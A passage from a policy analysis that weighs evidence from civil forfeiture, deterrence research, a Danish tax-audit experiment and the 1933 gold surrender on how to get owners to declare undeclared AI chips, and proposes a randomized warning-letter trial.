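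In 2015 New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture under state law, began requiring a conviction, and sent the proceeds to the state's general fund. The Institute for Justice compared crime there with crime in Colorado and Texas in the third edition of *Policing for Profit* (2020) and found no increase that it could attribute to the reform. However, Albuquerque, the state's largest city, continued to take cars under a local ordinance until 2018. The reform also ended both forfeiture without conviction and the police's financial interest in it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

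Stefan Cassella, a former federal prosecutor, defends civil forfeiture on different grounds in *The Case for Civil Forfeiture* (2008). He argues that the government needs it when a wrongdoer is dead, has fled or is unknown, or when the property belongs to someone else. Crime statistics hardly test that claim, because such cases are a small part of drug enforcement, though they would be a large part of enforcement against hidden chips.

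The drug studies are mostly a poor guide to chip forfeiture. Seizing $9,000 in cash from a dealer does not stop the next sale, and the dealer can earn the money again, whereas seizing 64 H100s removes the equipment itself. The findings about budgets are more relevant because they would apply to any agency that could keep or sell the chips it seized.

### Certainty and severity

In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin found good evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime, and little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences does. There is much less evidence on whether a higher chance of conviction after arrest has the same effect.

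Nagin also distinguishes two roles of the police. They arrest people after a crime, and their presence makes some crimes look too risky to attempt. He considers the second role more important for deterrence. Regular inspections of data centers, or a rule that operators must check each new customer's chips against the register, might deter evasion in a similar way.

This agrees with the 64-chip model, in which doubling the chance of discovery had more effect than doubling the personal penalty. But most of the research concerns street crime, and street offenders often act on impulse and give little weight to the distant future. A company deciding whether to declare $2 million of hardware can ask a lawyer what the penalty is. Severity may matter more to that company than to a burglar, and a small fine would deter nobody even if it were certain.

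Tax returns are a better comparison because they also depend on people declaring what they have. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Audits showed almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

The researchers also sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. People who received the letters declared more income, and a letter saying an audit was certain had a larger effect than one giving a 50 percent chance. The penalty for evasion was the same for everyone. Of the studies here, this one gives the clearest evidence that a credible chance of discovery leads people to declare, although the tax authority already knew who the taxpayers were, and income cannot be physically hidden the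 way chips can.

### Applying the evidence to undeclared chips

Losing a car changed drivers' behavior, while losing a transmitter often had no effect, probably largely because a car costs more to replace. In the gold case, it also mattered whether someone other than the owner knew where the gold was.

| Object | Replacing it | How officials find it | Payment for giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Affordable for some drivers, with an old car | Traffic stops | None |
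| Radio transmitter | Cheap and quick | Its signal | None |
| Gold in 1933 | Difficult to do legally | Bank records, if a bank was involved | $20.67 an ounce |
| AI chip | Expensive, and harder if new chips go straight to monitored facilities | Sales records, operators and informants | Set by the statute |

Chips most closely resemble gold, because they are valuable, compact, hard to replace and hard to detect from a distance. The gold program collected a great deal from people whose holdings were on record and probably much less from those who kept coins at home. A chip surrender program should likewise get good compliance from companies that bought openly and poor compliance from those that used several front companies.

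The strongest evidence supports a modest claim, that people cannot misuse an object while officials are holding it. DeYoung and the Ohio researchers measured this effect for drivers, and it should be even more reliable for hardware that costs millions of dollars. There is much weaker evidence that the threat of losing property deters people who have never been caught. DeYoung looked for such deterrence among drivers and did not find it. Kantor and his colleagues found less crime, but this may have had more to do with police than with criminals.

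None of the studies compares forfeiture alone with prosecution alone. In California, drivers lost their cars in addition to any other penalty. The Queens brothers faced fines and seizures, and gold holders faced prison before Congress added forfeiture. In the model, forfeiture does better when prosecutors rarely reach the owner. That result is still an inference from the model's assumptions, though the Campbell case is one example that supports it.

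A surrender program could produce better evidence. The agency would have to write to every buyer in the distributors' sales records anyway. It could randomly assign each buyer a letter warning of forfeiture, prosecution, or an inspector's visit within 60 days, as long as every letter was true. Comparing the share of each group that then declared their chips would test the threats directly, at least for owners whose addresses the agency knew.
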